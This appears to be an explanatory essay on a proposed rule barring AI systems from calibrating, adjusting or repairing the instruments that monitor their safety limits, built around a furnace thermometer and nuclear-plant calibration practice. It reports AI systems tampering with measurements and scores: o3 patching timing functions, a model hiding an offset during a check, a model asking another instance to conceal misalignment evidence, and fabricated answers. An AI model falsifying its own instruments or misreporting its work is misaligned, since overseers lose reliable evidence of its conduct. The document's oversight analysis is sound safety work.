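# What is lost when AI systems may not calibrate or repair their own instruments

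## What does the rule forbid, and what is it for?

The maintenance ban is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that act in the physical world, such as the software that runs a robotic laboratory or a spacecraft. It forbids these systems to calibrate, adjust or repair the instruments people use to check that they are keeping to their safety limits. A technician, an outside calibration service or possibly a separate machine has to do that work instead. The purpose is to stop a system from falsifying the evidence about its own conduct. The ban causes delays, because a machine that could correct its own thermometer in a second has to wait for somebody with permission to do it.

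Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a furnace, and a robot loads and removes the samples. The furnace must stay below 200 °C because the samples give off a toxic gas above that temperature. One thermometer measures the heat, and like most thermometers it drifts, which means its error grows over time. After some months it reads 3 °C too high, so a chamber at 190 °C shows as 193 °C. The AI system could correct the readings by changing a single number, the offset that the thermometer's software adds to every raw reading, to −3 °C.

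Now suppose the thermometer was accurate all along and the AI system enters minus 3 anyway. The furnace can then run at 202 °C while the display shows 199 °C. This is tampering, which means changing an instrument so that its readings show conditions as better than they are. The same command would have been good maintenance on a faulty thermometer, and it leaves the same line in the log, so an inspector who has only the log cannot tell which happened. A rule that only required the system to correct its thermometer honestly would therefore be very hard to enforce. The maintenance ban avoids this problem by taking the command away altogether.

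### A proof that depends on a thermometer

The readings matter most where people want to rely on a formal guarantee of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the serious failures. They want developers of risky systems to supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, with the uncertainty included. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

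For the furnace, the world model would describe how fast the chamber warms at a given heater current, how much heat leaks through the walls, and how the thermometer behaves. The specification would be that the temperature stays below 200 °C. The verifier would show that the control program keeps the modelled temperature under that limit in every situation the model allows.

The proof is about the modelled furnace, and the real one may differ. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple formula for the risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, then a system proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step lasts a minute and ε is one in ten thousand, that minimum probability is about 87 per cent after a day (1,440 steps) and about 36 per cent after a week. Drift makes this worse, and a constant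 ε doesn't account for it. The chance that the model misdescribes the thermometer rises with every week after the last calibration and falls when the thermometer is recalibrated. The guarantee therefore depends partly on maintaining the instruments, and so on whoever maintains them.

Instrument readings are needed at two points. First, even a perfect theory of physics is not enough to determine the present state of a particular furnace; as the paper acknowledges, people have to infer that from observation. Second, the paper recommends monitors that check during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the machine to a safe state. Such a monitor depends on an accurate sensor. If the furnace thermometer reads 3 °C low, the controller will heat the chamber until the reading matches the target, and the monitor will then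 receive exactly the numbers that the model predicts. The only trace of the error may be that the heater draws slightly more power than it should.

Dalrymple and colleagues take up a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for "provably compliant" hardware, which includes sensors with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, and sensors that erase their own cryptographic keys when someone interferes with them. These protect against break-ins, but not against an AI system that opens the thermometer's maintenance menu with a valid password and types in minus 3. The paper's main text doesn't say who should hold the password, and the maintenance ban is one answer to that question. The paper does describe the risk that motivates the ban: a system trained to maximise a reward signal can get more reward by seizing the mechanism that issues the signal than by doing what people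 wanted.

### Calibration, adjustment and repair

Metrologists, who study measurement, use "calibration" more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which calibrating a thermometer means making it read correctly. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines calibration as a two-step operation. First, someone compares what the instrument indicates with the values that measurement standards provide, keeping track of the uncertainty in both. Then they use the comparison to work out how to get from an indication to a measurement result.

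A technician might put the furnace thermometer's probe into a cell of freezing indium, a metal that freezes at 156.6 °C when pure. The cell is the reference standard, the object of known value. If the thermometer shows 159.6 °C, it reads 3 °C too high at that temperature. To know the error near 200 °C, the technician would want another point above it, such as the freezing point of tin at 231.9 °C. This procedure doesn't change the thermometer, which still shows the wrong number, but a certificate now gives the size of the error.

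Changing the thermometer is adjustment. JCGM's entry 3.11, *adjustment of a measuring system*, defines this as the set of operations that makes an instrument give prescribed indications for given values of the quantity, for example by shifting its zero or offset, or by altering its span (the gain). JCGM warns against confusing adjustment with calibration, which has to come first and usually has to be repeated afterwards. The "self-calibration" that manufacturers sell is often adjustment. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which was out for a vote from April to July 2026, keeps the two terms in separate chapters, adjustment with the properties of measuring devices and calibration with measurement standards. Its contents list has no entry for repair, a maintenance engineering term for restoring a damaged or failed instrument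 to working order, for example by replacing a dead probe.

A ban could cover only some of these operations, but each version would leave a problem. If it covered only adjustment, the AI system could dip the probe in the indium and report the error, and a technician would enter the correction. If the report were false, the technician would unknowingly do the tampering for the system. If the ban covered only calibration, the system could still enter any offset it liked but would have no approved way to find the right one. If the system could do only repairs, the robot arm might replace a dead probe within minutes, but the furnace would then stand cold until someone came to calibrate the new one. Repairs could also be used to tamper, since an arm that fits the new probe in a cooler corner of the chamber lowers every reading without changing any number in the software.

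This is why the ban names all three operations. It must also define the instrument to include the software that turns the raw signal into a reading. Otherwise it would not cover a correction made to the thermometer's signal in that software.

### Where the idea comes from

Bookkeepers have long followed a similar rule. The clerk who pays the bills does not also reconcile the bank statement, because a clerk who did both could steal and then certify that nothing was missing. This is called separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both do the work and certify it. Separating the duties means that a theft takes two dishonest people, and a business can separate them without suspecting its clerk.

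In computer science, the idea appears as separation of privilege, one of eight design principles for keeping unauthorised users away from data stored on shared machines. Saltzer and Schroeder listed the principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credit this one to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. The maintenance ban is stricter. A two-key rule would let the furnace's AI system propose an offset for a technician to confirm, but the ban excludes the system from both steps.

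David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, joined the two traditions in a 1987 paper. Military computer security was mostly about secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that a business has more to fear from people who alter its records than from people who read them, and that accountants already knew how to deal with this. In a purchase, for example, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third authorises the payment. Their most basic rule was that a person who certifies a procedure may not also carry it out. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting that the US standards agency and several computing bodies sponsored in response to the paper in October 1987.

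The furnace is the kind of case Clark and Wilson had in mind. The AI system has to read the temperature. The concern is that it could also alter the temperature record while being responsible for the heating.

Saltzer and Schroeder give other principles relevant to writing such a ban. They want every access to every object checked for authority, explicitly including access during maintenance. They also prefer rules that list what is allowed over rules that list what is forbidden. People soon notice a missing permission because the system refuses somebody, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed for years because the access goes through. For the furnace, this means giving the AI system only the right to read the thermometer, instead of listing forbidden commands.

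Access can also be indirect. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, they point out, one must check O'Hara's permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, and whether O'Hara can change who may change them. Similarly, an AI system without access to the offset may still be able to edit the list of people who have that access. The same reasoning applies to physical things. If the robot stores the indium cell, or writes the service history that the technician relies on, it can affect the reading through the technician.

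### Which instruments?

The ban comes in two forms. The narrow form covers only safety instruments, whose readings people use to check whether the AI system is obeying a safety rule. The wide form covers every instrument the system has, including task instruments, which are those the system uses to do its job and that no safety check relies on.

Much of the dispute about how much the rule would disrupt work comes from not saying whether the ban is narrow or wide. Besides the thermometer, the furnace robot has a balance for weighing samples, a camera for finding the crucible, and position sensors in the joints of its arm. Under the narrow ban, it can zero the balance before each weighing and recalibrate the camera after a knock. Under the wide ban, it must call somebody in every time. A critic who says the rule would bring an automated laboratory to a standstill has the wide ban in mind, and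 a defender who replies that it takes an occasional visit from a technician is thinking of the narrow one, so they can both be right.

One argument for the wide ban is that a task instrument can become a safety instrument. The balance becomes one when somebody sets a limit on how much material the robot may load. Task instruments can also affect safety through the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers will often have to learn parts of the model from data, and if the robot's own task instruments gathered that data, their errors would carry over into the proof. A narrow ban that lists only the thermometer leaves this gap, but closing it does not seem to require the wide ban. Someone else could calibrate the task instruments before the run that gathers the data, and leave them to the robot afterwards.

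The hard case is a sensor used for both control and safety. The furnace has one thermometer, which the AI system uses to control the heater and the safety check also reads. Because the safety check relies on it, the thermometer is a safety instrument, and even the narrow ban stops the system from calibrating or repairing it. In a machine that uses the same few sensors for every purpose, the narrow and wide bans have the same effect. Self-driving cars may be close to this. In the version that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, neural networks interpret what the car senses, and run-time monitors check that the car is still in the conditions its designers assumed. If the monitors rely on the same cameras and networks, the networks are part of a safety instrument, and the ban would stop the car's AI system from updating its own perception.

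Saltzer and Schroeder would count the shared thermometer as a warning sign. Their principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the parts that several users all depend on, because each shared part could carry information between them and has to satisfy them all. They present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a shared sensor is a reason to review the design carefully but not to reject it outright.

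The obvious remedy is to add a second thermometer used only for the safety check, which leaves the AI system free to maintain its own. If either thermometer can catch a dangerous temperature, the second one also makes a missed danger less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundant parts, in which two parts that fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two thermometers that each fail one time in a thousand would then fail together one time in a million. Independence is difficult to achieve, because two probes of the same make, ageing in the same hot chamber, will tend to drift in the same direction. If the AI system can reach both probes, the calculation no longer applies. A second thermometer also doesn't end the waiting, since the one used for the safety check still drifts and the AI system still may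 not touch it.

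## How serious is the risk that an AI system would falsify its own instruments?

Honest maintenance and tampering can leave the same line in the furnace's log. An honest correction uses an offset that cancels the thermometer's error. Suppose the uncorrected reading is 202 °C and the AI system enters an offset of −3 °C, so the display shows 199 °C. This is correct if the chamber is at 199 °C and the thermometer reads 3 °C too high. But if the chamber is at 202 °C, the thermometer was accurate and the offset makes the display wrong.

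Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data determine only the sum T + b, which is 202, and more data of the same kind will never separate T from b. Reading the thermometer every second instead of every minute only gives a more precise 202. A second thermometer helps a little, but it has an unknown error of its own. To find b, somebody has to put the probe where T is known. When the technician lowers the probe into the cell of freezing indium, T is 156.6 °C. With the −3 still in place, the first furnace's thermometer shows 156.6 and the second furnace's shows 153.6.

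Even this comparison fails if the AI system can interfere with it. A system with access to the offset could set it to zero while the probe was in the cell and restore the −3 afterwards, much as carmakers have programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. So the check has to be independent, measuring the same quantity by a route the AI system cannot influence. The heater's power consumption is not a reliable check. Heat leaks out roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the chamber and the room, so in a room at 20 °C a chamber at 202 °C needs only about 1.7 per cent more power than one at 199 °C. Slightly worn insulation has the same effect, and the system may also be able to edit the power meter's offset.

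*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into a test, with four datasets of texts in which several measurements point to a good outcome that may not have happened. In one dataset, short computer programs describe a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "robber" and a "protector" then make changes, and three measurements record the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. Sometimes the diamond is still there. In other cases the robber has swapped it for an equally hard rock and the protector has rewritten the shine and name measurements to always return the right answer for a diamond, so all three readings are the same as if the diamond were still there.

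The task was to train a model to tell real successes from fake ones without showing it the truth about the difficult cases. It did get a trusted set of simple cases in which nobody had tampered. For the furnace, these would be the runs straight after a technician's visit. The detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves instead of training a model to do it, so their results show how well tampering can be detected but not how often a model would do it.

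### Why would a system enter the wrong number?

The best-known reason is that developers may reward the system based on the reading. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. For example, the furnace controller might earn a point for each finished batch and lose points whenever the display goes above 200 °C. Batches finish sooner in a hotter chamber, so if the controller avoids the penalty by keeping T down, it finishes fewer of them. Lowering c also avoids the penalty, without slowing production. If the controller ever happens to lower c, training will reinforce that, even if the controller has no wish to deceive anybody.

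*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, draws on a 2021 paper by Tom Everitt and co-authors to distinguish reward hacking, which exploits an existing flaw in the scoring, from reward tampering, which alters the scoring itself. A controller that kept the hottest samples at the opposite end of the chamber from the thermometer would be reward hacking, and the maintenance ban does not prevent this. A controller that entered −3 would be reward tampering. Roger and colleagues call falsified readings of this kind measurement tampering.

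The error from a falsified instrument can also persist and compound. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that rewrite the software around them, because each version inherits the changes of the last, including any corrupted measurement. Similarly, a wrong thermometer offset entered in March still shifts every reading in October, and if the system uses that thermometer to calibrate a second one, it copies the error.

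A system can also enter the wrong correction in good faith. Say a technician has fitted better insulation and nobody has updated the system's model of the furnace. At the present heater power the model predicts 199 °C, the thermometer reads 202 °C, and the system sensibly concludes that the thermometer reads 3 °C too high. Once the system corrects for this, the thermometer will read 3 °C too low, just as if the system had tampered with it. Even a system with a sound method of estimating the error can do harm if it investigates the thermometer only when a high reading interrupts its work. It will correct the errors that make readings too high but leave the dangerous ones, which make readings too low.

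### An assistant that shares our goals

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an AI system that wants exactly what we want can still have reason to interfere with our view of the world. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows exactly what the reward depends on. In this version, each player also sees only part of the world. Because the players have no conflict of interest, any interference in the best solution is there for the human's benefit.

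Their definition of interference depends on a definition of information. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone who had the second could produce the first from it without knowing the true state of the world. In symbols, P̂ is at most as informative as P if there is a single function F, possibly random, such that for every state s, F(X) follows P̂(· | s) whenever X follows P(· | s). A thermometer that shows whole degrees is more informative than one that rounds to the nearest ten, because you can round 187 to 190 but can't recover 187 from 190.

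An action by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, while giving the human a strictly more informative observation. The requirement of equal effects excludes switching off a camera to save power, because leaving it on would use more power.

Emmons and colleagues show that in some games every optimal pair of strategies has the assistant taking such actions. In their example, a software package has ten versions, of which only some are available, and only some of those will work with the rest of the user's machine. The user sees the list of available versions, and the assistant sees which ones are compatible. The assistant cannot send a message, but it can hide entries from the list. The user then installs one version, and both score 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Hiding nothing is the only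 one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions that does not count as interference, but it leaves the user to guess which versions are compatible. The best policy is to hide every incompatible version.

The equivalent in a furnace would be a panel of ten temperature probes, some broken, from which an operator has to pick one to act on. If the AI system knows which are broken and can only blank displays, it should blank the broken ones. The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

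The −3 °C offset falls outside the definition because a constant offset destroys no information. Anyone who knows about it can add the 3 back, so it harms only an operator who doesn't know. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's strategy can allow for it and ends up less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. Tampering works only if the operator doesn't know about it. The theorem is therefore a poor model of a system that lies about the temperature. It better describes a system that blanks, smooths or filters readings because it has reason to think people will decide better without them.

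The conditions that remove the incentive are more useful for designing a rule. If the assistant knows nothing that the human's own observations don't reveal, there is always an optimal solution without interference. The same holds if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, because it can report that probes 3 and 7 are broken. Emmons and colleagues are cautious about this second result because messages take time to read, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

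The paper also considers the assistant's whole strategy instead of its single acts. A user who knows that the assistant always hides incompatible versions can learn more from the shortened list than from the full one, so on this view the hiding adds information, and interference is never strictly necessary for an optimal solution. But the human has to know the strategy, and nobody may be able to state the strategy of a large neural network.

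Other incentives arise when people don't act optimally. An assistant may make a choice between two similar machines look like a choice between two different kinds, to find out which kind the user prefers. That incentive goes away if the user and the assistant can message each other. Human error is harder to deal with. In another of the paper's examples, a user chooses between an option worth nothing and one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better option. The paper assumes that people make more mistakes when the options look close in value. Under its assumptions, the better option always looks 4 points ahead with the summary, and the user picks it about 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. With the manual, she picks it only 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 point, and her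 overall average is 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though neither side has any private information.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which an assistant could hide some of five products from a human, who then chose one. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as possible, which in effect made the choice for her. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased.

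All this suggests that a furnace system banned from blanking probe 7 or changing its offset should still be able to tell the operator that the probe is broken and give its reasons. Otherwise, the ban would sometimes suppress useful information along with the tampering.

### What AI systems have done to their own scores

A close software equivalent of entering −3 involves a timer. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its models o3 and o4-mini summarises tests by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In one task, o3 had to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster and was scored on the running time. METR found that the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. For example, it patched over the calls to the timing functions so that they would record a minimal time. The timer was the instrument here, and o3 changed the part that turns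 a clock signal into a reading.

Five out of 24 is 21 per cent, though with so few runs a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 42 per cent. Across all the tasks, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. Quoting a single rate for a model can therefore mislead, because the rate depends heavily on whether the task gives it an opportunity to cheat.

By June 2026, cheating had begun to distort METR's measurements. METR was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating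 at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

So the estimate changes by a factor of more than twenty depending on how someone classifies the attempts, and, as with the furnace log, no one can tell from a passing score which class an attempt belongs to. The examples METR describes differ from the timer, however, because the model obtained information it was not supposed to have and left the measuring device as it was. GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

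METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, which is a reason for caution about letting a second copy of the same model do the calibration.

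Britain's AI Security Institute has found similar behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems under clear rules, which all five models tried to get around. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. So asking a system whether it calibrated its thermometer honestly would probably be a weak safeguard.

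*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of current models. It gave nine AI agents tasks in ten categories, from mathematical proofs to locating a photograph. Most of the tasks contained a planted clue that led to a forbidden shortcut, such as a file with the answer. Finding the clue did not count as cheating unless the agent used it. Averaged over the categories, cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

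Cheating rates varied widely by type of task, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of the tedious-arithmetic category and in none of the software engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in all of the office work and in 2 per cent of the board games. If a model's record in board games is no guide to its record in office work, neither is a good guide to how it would treat a measuring instrument. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. They found that an explicit reminder, such as "Don't cheat!", could cut the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

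Reward gaming can reach beyond the test. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI named it as a contributing factor in its agents' July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. In August, METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Training appears to be part of the cause. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often in every pair, with increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding tasks and 43 per cent in others. They suggest that this gap probably arose because much of the training consisted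 of coding, and they think it might narrow as training spreads to other kinds of work. If so, a developer who trained models on furnace control, with scores taken from the furnace's own sensors, would create the conditions for tampering with those sensors.

One of the eight settings closely resembles falsifying a calibration record. A model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. A system that had to file a monthly calibration certificate could similarly invent a result when it hadn't made the measurement.

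### From timers to thermometers

These studies all took place in software. None gave a model a physical sensor to maintain, so they don't measure how often an AI system would falsify one.

The tampering seen in tests would be easy to repeat on a furnace, because the furnace's offset is a number in a settings file and o3 changed its timer with a similar edit. But the opportunity and the incentive may be missing. Most of the cheating in *CheatBench* consists of reading an answer that was left accessible, and a furnace has no answer key. The tests also give the model a goal that cheating helps it reach. If nothing in a controller's training or instructions depends on the safety thermometer, the controller lacks the main reason to falsify it, although it could still make good-faith errors. Developers can partly arrange this by keeping safety readings out of the reward, but they can't do so completely,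 because a high reading that shuts down the furnace means lost batches even if the reward doesn't penalize it.

Physical consequences also make some tampering easier to catch. A thermometer that was off by 40 °C would soon lead to ruined samples or a gas alarm. An error of 3 °C might cause neither, but it would be enough to hide a temperature slightly over a limit.

Falsifying an instrument is more serious in one respect, which is that the error persists. A model that patches a timer spoils only one run, because the next starts with a fresh copy, whereas a thermometer keeps its false offset until someone checks it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system calibrates weekly and has an independent 1 per cent chance each time of entering a self-serving offset. Over a year, the probability of at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. If the same inclination affects every calibration,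 the chances are not independent. Most systems might then never tamper while a few do so constantly, and an operator couldn't tell from the logs which kind was running the furnace.

Researchers could measure the rate of tampering directly by giving an agent a simulated furnace with a drifting thermometer, an editable offset and a production target. The agent would have to calibrate on a fixed schedule so that it could not choose convenient moments. Because the simulation records the true temperature, researchers could compare every correction with the real error, and random mistakes would fall on both sides of it. If the corrections tended to make the thermometer read low, and this bias grew when the production target rose, that would be strong evidence of tampering.

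## What does waiting for someone else to calibrate cost?

The loss from the maintenance ban depends mainly on whether people can anticipate the work. A simple model with invented figures for the furnace shows why. Nuclear power plants, where technicians have calibrated safety instruments on a fixed schedule for decades, provide real figures for comparison.

### Drift

The thermometer may read low, so the operator has to keep the displayed temperature some way below the 200 °C limit. This margin is called a guard band, and it has to widen as the last calibration gets older. After t days its width is

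g(t) = k·u₀ + d·t

Here u₀ is the uncertainty that remains right after calibration, 0.5 °C for this thermometer. The multiplier k reflects how cautious the operator is, and k = 2 covers about 95 per cent of errors if they follow a bell curve. The last term allows for drift, and d is the most the operator expects the thermometer to drift in a day, 0.1 °C. The guard band therefore starts at 1 °C and grows by 1 °C every ten days.

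Suppose the process has to run at 197 °C. That leaves room for a guard band of 3 °C, and since 1 + 0.1t = 3 when t = 20, the thermometer needs recalibrating every 20 days, or about 18 times a year. The operator knows the dates in advance, so if the technician needs five days' notice, the operator can call on day 15 and no production time is lost waiting for the technician. The furnace stands idle while the probe is in the reference cell, but that would happen even if the robot did the calibration. The ban costs only the technician's fee, which at $1,000 a visit comes to about $18,000 a year.

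The closer the furnace has to run to its limit, the shorter the interval between calibrations. At 195 °C it would be 40 days, and at 198 °C only ten. At 199 °C the guard band would fill the whole margin on the day of the calibration, so no schedule would work. A thermometer that drifted half as fast would double the interval, and may be cheaper for the operator than more visits. Some instruments, including those that control quantum processors, drift too fast for visits to keep them calibrated.

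### Faults

A broken probe gives no notice. Suppose that the thermometer develops a fault once in every 60 days of running, on average, and that the technician takes five days to come and fix it. These five days are the response delay. If λ is the rate of faults (here 1/60 per day) and L is the delay, the furnace runs for an average of 1/λ days and then stands idle for L days. The share of time lost is

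L / (1/λ + L) = λL / (1 + λL)

which is 5/65, or about 7.7 per cent. That comes to 28 days a year. If the robot could have replaced the probe in an hour, the furnace would have lost about six hours a year instead.

| Response delay | Share of time lost | Lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 6 days |
| 5 days | 7.7% | 28 days |
| 2 weeks | 19% | 69 days |
| 1 month | 33% | 122 days |

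The ban would make little difference to a factory with a technician on site. A remote station that gets a monthly supply flight would lose a third of the year to waiting, and the delay for a spacecraft can be longer than its mission.

These figures are for the narrow ban and a single safety thermometer. Under the wide ban, a fault in any instrument the robot needs can stop the work. If it needs ten, each as fault-prone as the thermometer, and each fault means a separate five-day wait, λ rises to 10/60 and the furnace loses 45 per cent of its time.

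### Running cooler instead of stopping

If a fault makes the thermometer less accurate but doesn't destroy it, the operator may not have to shut the furnace down. The operator can widen the guard band and run the chamber at a lower temperature until the technician arrives.

This works only if the process tolerates a cooler chamber. Suppose it does, and that each degree below 197 °C reduces output by 4 per cent. A power surge has damaged the thermometer's electronics, and the manufacturer says this kind of damage shifts the reading by at most 6 °C. The operator adds 6 °C to the guard band and runs the furnace at 191 °C, which reduces output by 24 per cent. Over five days, the operator loses the equivalent of 1.2 days' output instead of five. If all the faults were like this, the yearly loss would fall from 28 days to about seven.

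A guard band can't compensate for a dead probe, because nobody can say how wrong its readings are. The operator also needs someone other than the AI system to say how large the error could be, because a system rewarded for output would benefit from describing every fault as small. The operator would then choose too narrow a guard band.

The guard band can also reduce output when nothing has broken. The example has so far assumed that the furnace gains nothing from running above 197 °C. If output instead kept rising by 4 per cent a degree, a system that recalibrated its thermometer every day could run at about 199 °C all year. With a visit every 20 days, the furnace would start at 199 °C and have to cool gradually to 197 °C, averaging 198 °C. Leaving aside the time that the calibrations take, running one degree cooler on average would lose about 14 days of production a year. Planned maintenance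 therefore loses little production only where the machine doesn't need to work close to its limit.

### The break-even point

The ban is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than what it costs. Let p₀ be the yearly probability, without the ban, that the AI system falsifies a safety instrument and somebody suffers harm as a result. Let p₁ be the same probability with the ban. It won't be zero, because the system may find an indirect route such as misleading the technician. If H is the size of the harm in dollars and C is the yearly cost of the ban, the ban pays when

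(p₀ − p₁) · H > C

or, dividing by H, when the reduction in probability is greater than C/H.

Suppose each lost day costs $10,000 and a poisoning accident at the furnace would do $50 million of harm. The 28 days then cost about $281,000, and C/H is 0.56 per cent. To be worth that, the ban has to lower the yearly probability of harmful tampering by at least 0.56 percentage points, or about one accident prevented per 178 years of running the furnace. Paying for the 18 scheduled visits raises the threshold to 0.6 points. Counting only lost time, the threshold is 0.005 points if a technician can always come within an hour and 2.4 points if the delay is a month.

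People know some of these inputs much better than others. The operator can estimate C from maintenance records, but a single furnace has few faults to count. If it had six last year, the true average could be anywhere from about two to 13 a year. The cost should include only the faults that the AI system could have fixed. If half need a part that the robot can't fit, the ban causes only half the loss. A lost day is also worth less if the operator can catch up on production later.

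The harm is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people are nearby and how soon someone notices the gas. The threshold also depends on who pays for the harm. An operator whose liability is capped at $5 million will calculate a threshold of 5.6 percentage points and may reject a ban that would benefit everyone else. But a company that an accident would bankrupt has reason to accept the ban even below the break-even point, which accounts only for average losses.

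The reduction in probability is the least certain input. In the earlier illustration of weekly calibrations, the system makes at least one false entry in 41 per cent of years. If one in a hundred of those years ended in an accident, the ban could lower the yearly risk of an accident by at most 0.41 percentage points, which is too little to justify it. If it were one in fifty, the ban could lower the risk by up to 0.82 points and might be worth the money. Nobody has measured the rate of false entries or the share that would do harm, so the formula alone cannot determine whether the ban is justified. An operator can use it to work out how large the risk would have to be to justify the ban, and to see that halving the response delay is nearly as good as halving C.

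### What nuclear plants found

Nuclear plants use pressure transmitters to measure the pressure of water or steam, and to work out water levels and flow rates. Some of these sensors feed the system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Technicians have traditionally calibrated the important ones once per fuel cycle, or every 18 to 24 months. This arrangement resembles the maintenance ban in that the work waits for an authorised person, although the reason isn't a fear of falsified readings. It has also produced decades of records.

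Plants also use guard bands. US rules require the automatic shutdown to act before a reactor exceeds a safety limit, so engineers allow for instrument error when they set the trigger point. At each calibration, a technician compares the transmitter's error with an "as-found" tolerance, the most that an instrument in good order should have drifted since its last calibration. A larger error suggests that the transmitter isn't working as the safety calculation assumes.

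In August 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a method that lets plants do fewer of these calibrations. Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS), which sells the method as a service, developed it with government funding, according to the Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). Plants usually have several transmitters measuring the same quantity, and the plant computer already stores their readings. Software averages each group's readings and flags any transmitter that strays too far from the average, but it does not adjust any of them. A technician calibrates the flagged transmitters at the next opportunity and can leave most of the others alone.

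Sizewell B, a British plant, used this approach long before any American one. The plant weights each reading by the number of other readings that agree with it. In an example from the Electric Power Research Institute's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006), three transmitters show 76.6, 76.3 and 76.1 bar, and readings agree if they are within 0.2 bar of each other. The highest reading agrees with neither of the others and gets no weight, so the estimate is 76.2 bar.

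The case for the method was that technicians usually found nothing to correct when they calibrated transmitters manually. Only about 10 per cent of the transmitters they calibrated needed adjusting after a whole fuel cycle, according to AMS figures in the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. At Sizewell B, under about 5 per cent drifted out of tolerance in one cycle.

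The furnace schedule would probably be wasteful for the same reason. It assumes that the thermometer always drifts at the fastest plausible rate, which most instruments don't. If the operator could compare several independent thermometers, they might need far fewer than 18 visits a year. But a calibration that finds no drift is still useful as a check for tampering. The nuclear figures show how rarely good transmitters need adjusting, so they aren't a guide to how often somebody should inspect an instrument that an AI system has a motive to falsify.

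### What the visits cost

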